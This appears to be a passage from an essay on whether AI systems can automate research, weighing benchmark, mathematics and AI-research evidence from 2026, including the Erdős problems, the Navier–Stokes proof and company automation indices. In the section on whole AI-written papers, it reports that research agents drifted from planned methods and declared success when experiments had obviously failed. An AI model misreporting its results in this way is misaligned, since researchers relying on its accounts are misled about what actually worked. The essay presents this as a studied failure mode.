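The organisers had meanwhile prepared a harder test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the abilities it would require, including exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a set of games with no instructions or stated objective. A player might push a block, see a door change colour, and have to find out whether this was progress. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, because the organisers define general AI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

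People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another.

Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the belief that LLM-based systems can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Chollet's supporters could answer that research differs from these games because a player only has to discover a goal the designer chose, whereas Deutsch thought a scientist has to create one. Developers can also prepare for games of this general kind once they know the format. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming Astra is a general AI, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target"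 that needs new tests as AI improves. That is a sensible way to develop tests, but if a sceptic always finds the missing ability only in the next version, no result can prove the sceptic wrong.

### Where an LLM ends

Astra's two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves, and can determine how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. The foundation compares models using its Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. Its Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the context window. Changing the software around the network therefore made a difference of 37 percentage points.

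Neither a model nor a harness can take this test without the other, so the headline of the news site The Next Web's article on the scores, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), is only half right. People who use "LLM" for the network alone could credit it with 62.7%, though even that score required the Standard harness, which is software outside the network. Those who count the harness as part of the LLM can claim 99.9%.

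LeCun defines an LLM narrowly, as little more than the network itself. He says that systems in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and a second network chooses the best are "no longer pure LLMs". In his view, they carry out a primitive form of the search that intelligence requires. If such a system made a great discovery, he could count it as evidence for his theory. Byrnes doesn't separate an LLM from the software around it, so the same discovery would count against him. Both men would say that LLMs aren't enough, but Byrnes's position is therefore riskier and more informative.

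"LLMs can't do research" is hard to refute while the boundary can move. A sceptic can credit any success to the search program, the proof checker or the person who designed the harness. A believer has a similar escape, because any failure might be the fault of a bad harness, and Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% makes that excuse quite plausible. A commenter on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* proposed separating three claims:

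- The present design will never become a general AI, however large developers make it.
- A transformer will never become one if its training consists of predicting text, though other training might work.
- A language model built on a transformer will never become one, though another design or training process might work.

If a transformer made a discovery after extensive reinforcement learning, that would cast doubt on the third claim but would not refute the second.

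Byrnes, who now regrets using the word "plateau", extends his comparison with chess engines by saying that an engine would level off at about 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. To make the comparison testable, a sceptic has to say in advance which tasks correspond to the trivia, as Byrnes did with linear algebra.

Experimenters can separate the network's contribution from the harness's by changing one part at a time. They could keep the OpenAI harness but replace the network with a weaker one or with a simple program that makes random moves. If the score fell sharply, the stronger network was contributing something that the harness could not.

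### The case that LLM-based systems are enough

Supporters of LLM-based systems can concede much of what LeCun and Byrnes say about the network alone, because developers no longer rely only on text prediction. A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof, as LeCun himself points out, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen reasoning that no person ever wrote down. Tools let the system run calculations or control instruments, so it can learn from the world as well as from text. Logan Wright, who has Claude running an optics experiment at Yale, says it "interacts with the world through language and code only". That may be enough wherever a computer controls the apparatus. Given a long time to work, the system can also keep notes and start again after failed attempts.

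An AI system doesn't have to think as people do to automate research. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by checking far more positions than any person could consider. A research system might similarly try ten thousand mostly poor ideas, reject nearly all of them, and find a result that a good scientist would reach by insight. This works best where checking an idea takes little time and money. If each idea needs a year-long experiment on animals, testing ten thousand of them isn't feasible.

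The commenter who debated Byrnes also argued that AI research may not need the kind of learning that linear algebra requires. Statistics, machine learning and computer engineering already have well-developed concepts, and many improvements to AI would need very few new ones. LLM-based systems might therefore automate AI research first and discover the missing learning algorithm afterwards. Karnofsky's feedback loop could then start with LLMs even if Byrnes is right that they will never be a general AI. Some of the forecasting models discussed later assume that present methods can at least automate AI research.

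Recent tests in physics support the optimists where problems have definite answers. An October 2026 report on the Russian site iXBT, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* ("GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems in theoretical physics"), describes fifty unpublished problems, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five models solved 21. Switching off internet access made little difference. The one problem no model solved was to recover a differential equation from a curve. The orbit network failed at a similar task, but the wording of this problem was ambiguous.

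Some earlier low scores were also due to flawed tests. Researchers from Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had counted as wrong, and according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, only 12 contained real physics errors. One leading model's score on the CritPt benchmark rose from about 32% to 94.4%, though the figures aren't directly comparable, because the higher one covers only the 54 problems the researchers kept and counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Even so, the original scores were faulty evidence for the claim that LLMs can't do physics.

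The fifty problems tested known methods, and somebody had already chosen and stated each one. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can run research from end to end. The physicist Suvrat Raju, quoted in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* ("Will AI achieve a breakthrough in physics?"), says current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying.

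*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tries to bring testing closer to research. It starts from real research projects, divides each one into scenarios that would come up during the work, and uses expert-checked questions about each scenario. A wrong answer can then be traced to a particular step in a particular project, which isn't possible with a general science quiz. The evaluation compares successive models up to GPT-5, so it predates all the models in the iXBT report. Some of its questions are multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark but puts the right answer among the options, whereas a scientist with an unexplained result has no list to choose from.

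### Choosing an explanation and inventing one

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in the position paper *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) that LLMs can choose among known explanations but can't invent new ones. He uses the traditional division of reasoning into three kinds: deduction draws conclusions from rules, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. He thinks LLMs are already good at induction and are fast becoming good at deduction. In his view, they can also manage the easier sort of abduction, in which a doctor picks the most likely disease from those already known, but not the harder sort, which requires inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

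Zahavy's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curving of space and time. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that a machine which learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Newton's theory fitted the observations very well, apart from a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet. Einstein started instead by imagining how free fall would feel, and realised that a falling person would not feel their own weight. Zahavy concludes that such leaps depend on bodily experience, which text can't supply.

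There was an error to find, but it lay in a conflict between two theories rather than in the observations. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas Einstein's own theory of 1905 allowed nothing to travel faster than light. A machine that checked accepted theories for contradictions could have found this one from the texts alone. Finding it would not have resolved it, and Zahavy may be right that the resolution was the difficult part. But other physicists also had bodily experience and had read Newton, and nearly all of them failed to make the leap, so bodily experience can't be what set Einstein apart. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers a different account, in which real abduction begins when a theory "can no longer afford to preserve its existing rules".

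*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) uses mathematics to argue that an LLM's knowledge lies strictly within limits set by the content and dates of its training data. Even if this is so, a system can work out things that are not in its data. For example, the program BACON found Kepler's law from a table that had no column for *D*³/*P*².

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from an earlier proof about hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present falsehoods as facts. The paper defines a discovery as a true statement that wasn't in the training data. Under the proof's original assumptions, no learning algorithm could make discoveries, which is a good reason to doubt those assumptions. The paper therefore assumes a narrow frontier of conjectures that the data make plausible but don't settle, and derives a limit on how many discoveries a model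 can make there for each falsehood it produces. If that is right, a productive research system will also produce many wrong conjectures, and its value will depend on how well something else separates them from the discoveries.

### Training on the past

A more direct way to find out whether an LLM can make the leap is to train one only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed several versions of this test. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports a specific version, in which the training data stops at 1911 and the system has to produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Mentat's *The Einstein test*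 reports that at a Google event in May 2026 he set the cutoff at 1905 and asked for special relativity. He said current systems "clearly can't" do it. The same month, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

A hobbyist has tried something similar with a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on texts from before 1900. Mentat reports occasional signs of real physics but no genuine derivation. This is weak evidence about LLMs in general, because the model was tiny by current standards and was trained on far less text than a modern one. It might have failed even if its training data had included the physics it was meant to derive.

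A larger model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English texts published before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* says that the model's builders, led by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine, compared it with a twin trained on modern text. If the twin also fails a physics problem, Talkie-1930's failure can't be attributed to its not having seen the later discovery. But Einstein had published both theories of relativity long before 1931, so a test of whether Talkie-1930 can infer a discovery would need a later one, such as nuclear fission.

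*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose cut-off date falls between the two theories, which would suit Hassabis's version about general relativity. Its developers checked for leaks of later knowledge by testing it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests that modern text got into the training data, for example through a recent introduction to an old book. They also measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of events from each year. This began to fall shortly before the cut-off and stayed lower afterwards, as expected if the model had little information about later events. But for a test on relativity, one leaked paragraph about Einstein could matter more than many leaked facts about battles and elections.

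Other researchers keep a modern model and disguise the question. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a disguise can change the result. An open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations had reinterpreted the subject. In one case, the right answer was Einstein's theory of relativity rather than Lorentz's theory of the aether. Over 60 trials, the model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names. When the researchers replaced them with meaningless ones, it was right 48% of the time, which is about as good as guessing. It still got relativity right every time with the names replaced, because a formula in the theory is recognisable whatever its symbols are called.

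The model may have been remembering the history of science instead of reasoning about it, but that can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Two of the experiment's five episodes were fictional, so the model can't have read about them, yet its accuracy on those fell from 83% to 25% with meaningless names. The change of names must therefore have removed something besides the chance to remember, perhaps the ordinary meanings that a person would also use to understand the problem.

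Even with a perfect cut-off, the test would face the objection raised against equation-finders such as BACON, that whoever picks the evidence does part of the thinking. Mentat describes Hassabis's test as giving the machine the era's puzzling experimental results, which nobody had picked out for Einstein. A success with this help would still refute the claim that LLMs can't invent concepts, especially if the machine repeated it for several other discoveries. A failure would be harder to interpret, because there might have been too little text from before the cut-off to train on.

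If a problem is still unsolved, its answer can't have leaked to the model. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal about quantum gravity that he had worked on extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Physicists may take years to decide whether the proposal is right. They would then need a record of the collaboration to tell whether the main idea came from Chandrasekaran or Astra.

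### If another kind of AI is needed

Even if LLMs are not enough, machines that can do research may not be far away. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait for the next big advance using Lindy's Law, the rule that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. If *T* years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The essay adds that companies now have enough computing power to scale up a new method quickly.

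The rule considers only the time since the last advance. It also applies to the next advance of a given size, which may not be the one that research needs. The transformer was such an advance, and LeCun and Byrnes don't think it supplied the missing ability. But their arguments don't support a long wait any better than the rule does. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that ten or twenty years would be more than enough time to invent and develop AI techniques that did not yet exist. LeCun does expect AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time", with people directing it much as a supervisor directs a doctoral student. He also notes that this relationship is meant to make the student independent.

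## What AI systems have done in mathematics and AI research

A machine can test ideas in mathematics and most AI research without waiting for laboratory experiments, so if LLM-based systems can do research anywhere, they should manage it in these two fields first. Success is easier to check in mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof from beginning to end, whereas no program can decide whether a finding about neural networks is true, new and worth knowing.

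Mathematicians who want a computer to check a proof often write it in Lean, a programming language in which they spell out an argument in very small steps. A program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. The kernel can't check whether the Lean statement matches the theorem people had in mind, or whether the theorem is interesting.

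### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's best-known problems. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

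Outsiders could not tell from these announcements how many problems the models had failed to solve, or how much help they had received. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website about Erdős's problems. They designed a test that would supply the denominator:

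1. Bloom went through the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026 and picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. This gave 68 conjectures.
2. Each conjecture had a statement in Lean. Fifty came from a public library, and an AI system wrote the other eighteen, which Bloom reviewed.
3. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, but no internet access and no human guidance.
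4. The model had to prove the conjecture or its opposite. A separate program rechecked the proof in isolation, so a model could not cheat by changing the statement or adding an assumption.

Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but went over budget, at a cost of $405. This was possible because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending at a cheaper model's rate.

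Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. These attempts don't count towards its score, but they give some idea of how much luck was involved:

| Problem | What the conjecture said | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all selections from *n* whole numbers have different totals, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
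| 74 | A network can be as close as one likes to needing two colours and still need infinitely many | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Adding pairs from a large set of numbers produces many different prime factors | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how fast links can multiply while avoiding some pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

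Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was eighteen, and is probably the oldest open problem he posed. The goal is to choose *n* positive whole numbers so that every selection of them has a different total, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, but {1, 2, 3} fails because 1 + 2 = 3. Doubling each time gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 8 for four numbers, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and its largest number is 7. Before Astra, the best known method brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought it could not go below some fixed percentage of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can go below any positive percentage, provided *n* is large enough.

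In the scored run, each solution cost about $10,000, counting failures. Across all the attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 to solve five problems, or about $44,000 each. Much of the money went on 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 other conjectures, which suggests that running the same model again seldom helps when a problem is far too hard for it. A newer model may do much better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by humans or AI, but many came from an unreleased OpenAI model.

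The requirement to use Lean may also have lowered the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. A model with a correct argument could spend its whole budget before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

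By the task definition, Astra automated the proving of these five conjectures, including the checking. People chose the questions, and Bloom worked on explaining the answers. He found the proof for problem 1 more natural after recasting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Whether Astra ran the whole cycle of inquiry depends on what counts as an experiment in mathematics. It could form an argument, test it in Lean, and revise it when the test failed. One successful attempt lasted 84 hours. But Astra's goal was fixed, so it could not have dropped the conjecture for a better one.

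Adamczewski and Bloom also say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work it is often much harder to find the crucial lemmas (intermediate results) than to prove them. This is partly a point in Astra's favour, because on these problems it had to find for itself whatever lemmas its proofs needed.

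### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about ninety years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inward, growing thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

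According to the company, the work went like this:

1. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Problems had been solved. They set groups of agents, all running a new internal model, to work on every Millennium Problem still open and on a few other problems.
2. They asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.
3. Nearly a hundred agents, working for about fifty hours, solved an easier version of the problem about a fluid without viscosity.
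4. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents over from the other Millennium Problems and gave them the solution to the easier version.
5. They used Codex, another OpenAI system, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.
6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents found the proof. Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

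Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

By the task definition, the agents automated most of this project. It is a weaker example under the cycle definition, because the agents proposed, tested and discarded approaches to the problem, but people decided which problem deserved more effort and when the groups should share ideas. Those decisions may have mattered a great deal, since the Navier–Stokes group might have found nothing if the researchers had left the agents evenly divided among the problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline, but its summary credits "mathematicians at OpenAI" with the result.

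The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who may also have contributed without meaning to. They had shown that a singularity can form in a fluid without viscosity when a force acts on it. OpenAI's agents had solved the version without a force. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the two men accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If a crucial idea did reach the agents that way, they would deserve less credit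 for originality, but the proof would be just as valid.

### What Lean checked

Soon after the announcement, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean proof with the paper that OpenAI had published alongside it. They first used a much simpler example to show how the two could differ. They gave Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a false proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, but it corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the Lean version might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

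Bastounis and his co-authors also found several mismatches between the written Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean version. The paper claims to control a certain function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output, but the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a substantially different argument. They conclude that the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written proof, which needs the same refereeing as any other. They don't say that the paper is wrong.

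They also present a mathematical result that no computer can faithfully translate ordinary mathematical writing in every case. The result covers every possible text, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and doesn't prevent careful people from translating a particular paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in the autumn that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

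Someone who only wants to know whether singularities can form therefore has good evidence that they can. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and for that they need an explanation that matches the proof Lean checked. Two months after the announcement, they were still trying to follow the proof.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them by the same internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of those problems, the model made progress on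 about one in eleven. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt.

Using single agents is very different from using the huge group of agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and much cheaper. But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the company got its results this way. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or computing time for each problem, although its advisers had recommended publishing such details. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says people should treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate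 the results.

One striking result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the zeta function can equal zero. The model enlarged the region known to contain no zeros, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that for a human the result would be "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. This result was one of the exceptions to the fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up to make it easier to read.

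OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released a day earlier because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the release. This is a minimum, since it counts only the errors found by then.

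By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of their proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Checking the rest would take a great deal of human work, judging by a project called First Proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, and the organisers ran four AI systems on them. Thirty expert referees then assessed the 39 answers for correctness, originality and clarity, with two or three referees to each answer. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. With two or three referees per manuscript, 722 manuscripts would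 need about 1,400 to 2,200 reports.

Some of OpenAI's manuscripts would also be unpleasant to referee. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and ACS mentions an experienced mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. If nobody can understand a proof, people may have trouble building on it even after Lean has accepted it. In those cases the model has done a mathematician's work of finding a proof, but people still have to explain it.

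Nobody outside OpenAI knows who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested that the model might have posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI carried out more of the research cycle here than in any of the other mathematical cases, because it both found and answered questions. OpenAI could show who chose the questions by publishing its prompts. Even then, somebody would have to show that the model could pick out the good questions from the thousands it might have asked.

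On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, for any number of dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computations must be. It published both. It also said that its model had proved the existence part of another Millennium Problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Outsiders can't judge that claim until the committee releases the proof.

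### Whole papers about AI

In mathematics, an AI system that produces ten wrong proofs and one right one can discard the wrong ones by running the proof checker Lean. Ding and colleagues find that the clearest successes of LLMs elsewhere also rely on an automatic check. They mention FunSearch, in which an LLM proposed programs and an evaluator ran them, so only programs that worked counted as progress. A paper about AI usually has no such check. Its program may run and its graph may be accurate even when the comparison is unfair or the conclusion doesn't follow.

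The AI Scientist, the paper-writing program from 2024, was an early attempt to automate the whole research process. Its developers, who described a later version in a 2026 paper, submitted three of that version's manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The program came up with the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. People chose the workshop and which manuscripts to submit. One of the three passed peer review.

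The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so about two of the three manuscripts would have passed if they had been as good as the average submission. Only one did, which is slightly disappointing, although three manuscripts are too few to prove much. The acceptance was good evidence that a machine could do every task needed to produce an acceptable workshop paper. It was weaker evidence that the machine could tell a good result from a bad one, because the reviewers and the people who selected the manuscripts did that.

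*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper using a chain of six LLM agents, each responsible for a stage of research. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that passed review by both people and AI systems at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author.

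They found six recurring problems. The agents fell back on whatever was common in their training data and drifted from the planned method when it became difficult. They lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks, lacked knowledge of the field, and designed experiments with poor scientific taste. They also declared success when an experiment had obviously failed. Later models with better memories may have overcome some of these problems. The false claims of success matter most under the cycle definition, because a system that can't recognise a failed experiment has no reason to revise its hypothesis.

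Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided ordinary peer review, which they consider overstretched and unreliable. They used what they call a "shadow evaluation":

1. They took a high-quality paper that its authors had not yet published, so its answer could not be in a model's training data.
2. They gave an AI agent the paper's central research question, but not its answer.
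3. The agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing in which to investigate the question.
4. The authors of the original paper graded what it produced.

Researchers tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

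The authors were well qualified to judge because they had spent months on the same questions, though they might have been too harsh on an approach that differed from their own. Two papers are also a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the result matches what Trehan and Chopra found, and it shows the difference between two definitions that people often confuse. By the task definition, the agents had automated the engineering, which takes up much of a researcher's week. They also carried out the steps of the cycle by running experiments and writing up their conclusions, but the people who knew the subject best did not think those conclusions answered the question.

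In engineering, as in a Lean proof, the computer soon reports when something is wrong. A program crashes or a training run fails to improve, and the agent can try again as often as its budget allows. An agent that has misunderstood the research question gets no such feedback. To train or correct it, developers would need people like those who wrote those two papers to judge each of many attempts.

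Other researchers can seldom repeat the judgement. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had publicly available code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had a reported method for checking that a result was new. Such checks matter for any claim of discovery, because an LLM may present an idea from its training data as new.

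### The companies' own research

OpenAI and Anthropic use their models for AI research every day, so they have far more evidence than two conference papers provide, but they choose what to measure and publish.

On 6 September, OpenAI said in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated AI researcher it hopes to have by March 2028. The company defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, its systems met this definition.

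The need for human help makes the achievement of OpenAI's agents look more modest. Help Net Security, a computer security news site, reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This figure leaves out the tasks that failed. If 60 of 100 tasks succeeded and a person had to help with 33 of those, the agents would have completed only 27 on their own. The figure also doesn't distinguish between restarting a stalled program and noticing that the whole approach was wrong.

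An intern who sometimes needs help can still save a researcher a great deal of time, so under the task definition, OpenAI gets credit for the parts of research that its systems do. OpenAI doesn't claim that the intern is a scientist, and under the cycle definition it isn't one, because somebody else decides what to investigate and what to do about the answer.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published the same month, is meant to measure the extent of automation across all the company's AI research and development. It sorts work into levels. At the level called AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise it, which resembles grade 4, the second highest, on Epoch AI's scale for research tasks. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% by August.

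Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model might give Claude too much credit, for instance if Claude wrote nearly all the text in a project's records but the decisive suggestion was one sentence from a person in a meeting. If the models overrated Claude equally in February and August, that could not easily explain such a large rise. But the models' rating standards might have changed, or staff might have begun to keep records that showed Claude's part more clearly. Anthropic could test this by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the same projects without knowing the models' ratings.

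The index also measures the share of work that Claude leads. That share could rise quickly if a company gave Claude many projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, even if the most important research went on as before. It would therefore help to know whether the company was making faster progress. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and Claude reduced it to nothing. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, it would have to eliminate half of its working time. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to supervise Claude's work. If people spend most of the remaining time deciding which experiments to run with scarce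 computing power and which results to believe, automating more engineering won't speed the company up much more.

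## What AI systems have done in the laboratory

Research in biology and chemistry also includes bench work. Whether automating science includes that work depends partly on the definition, but several experiments in 2026 showed that much can go wrong between a plan and its result.

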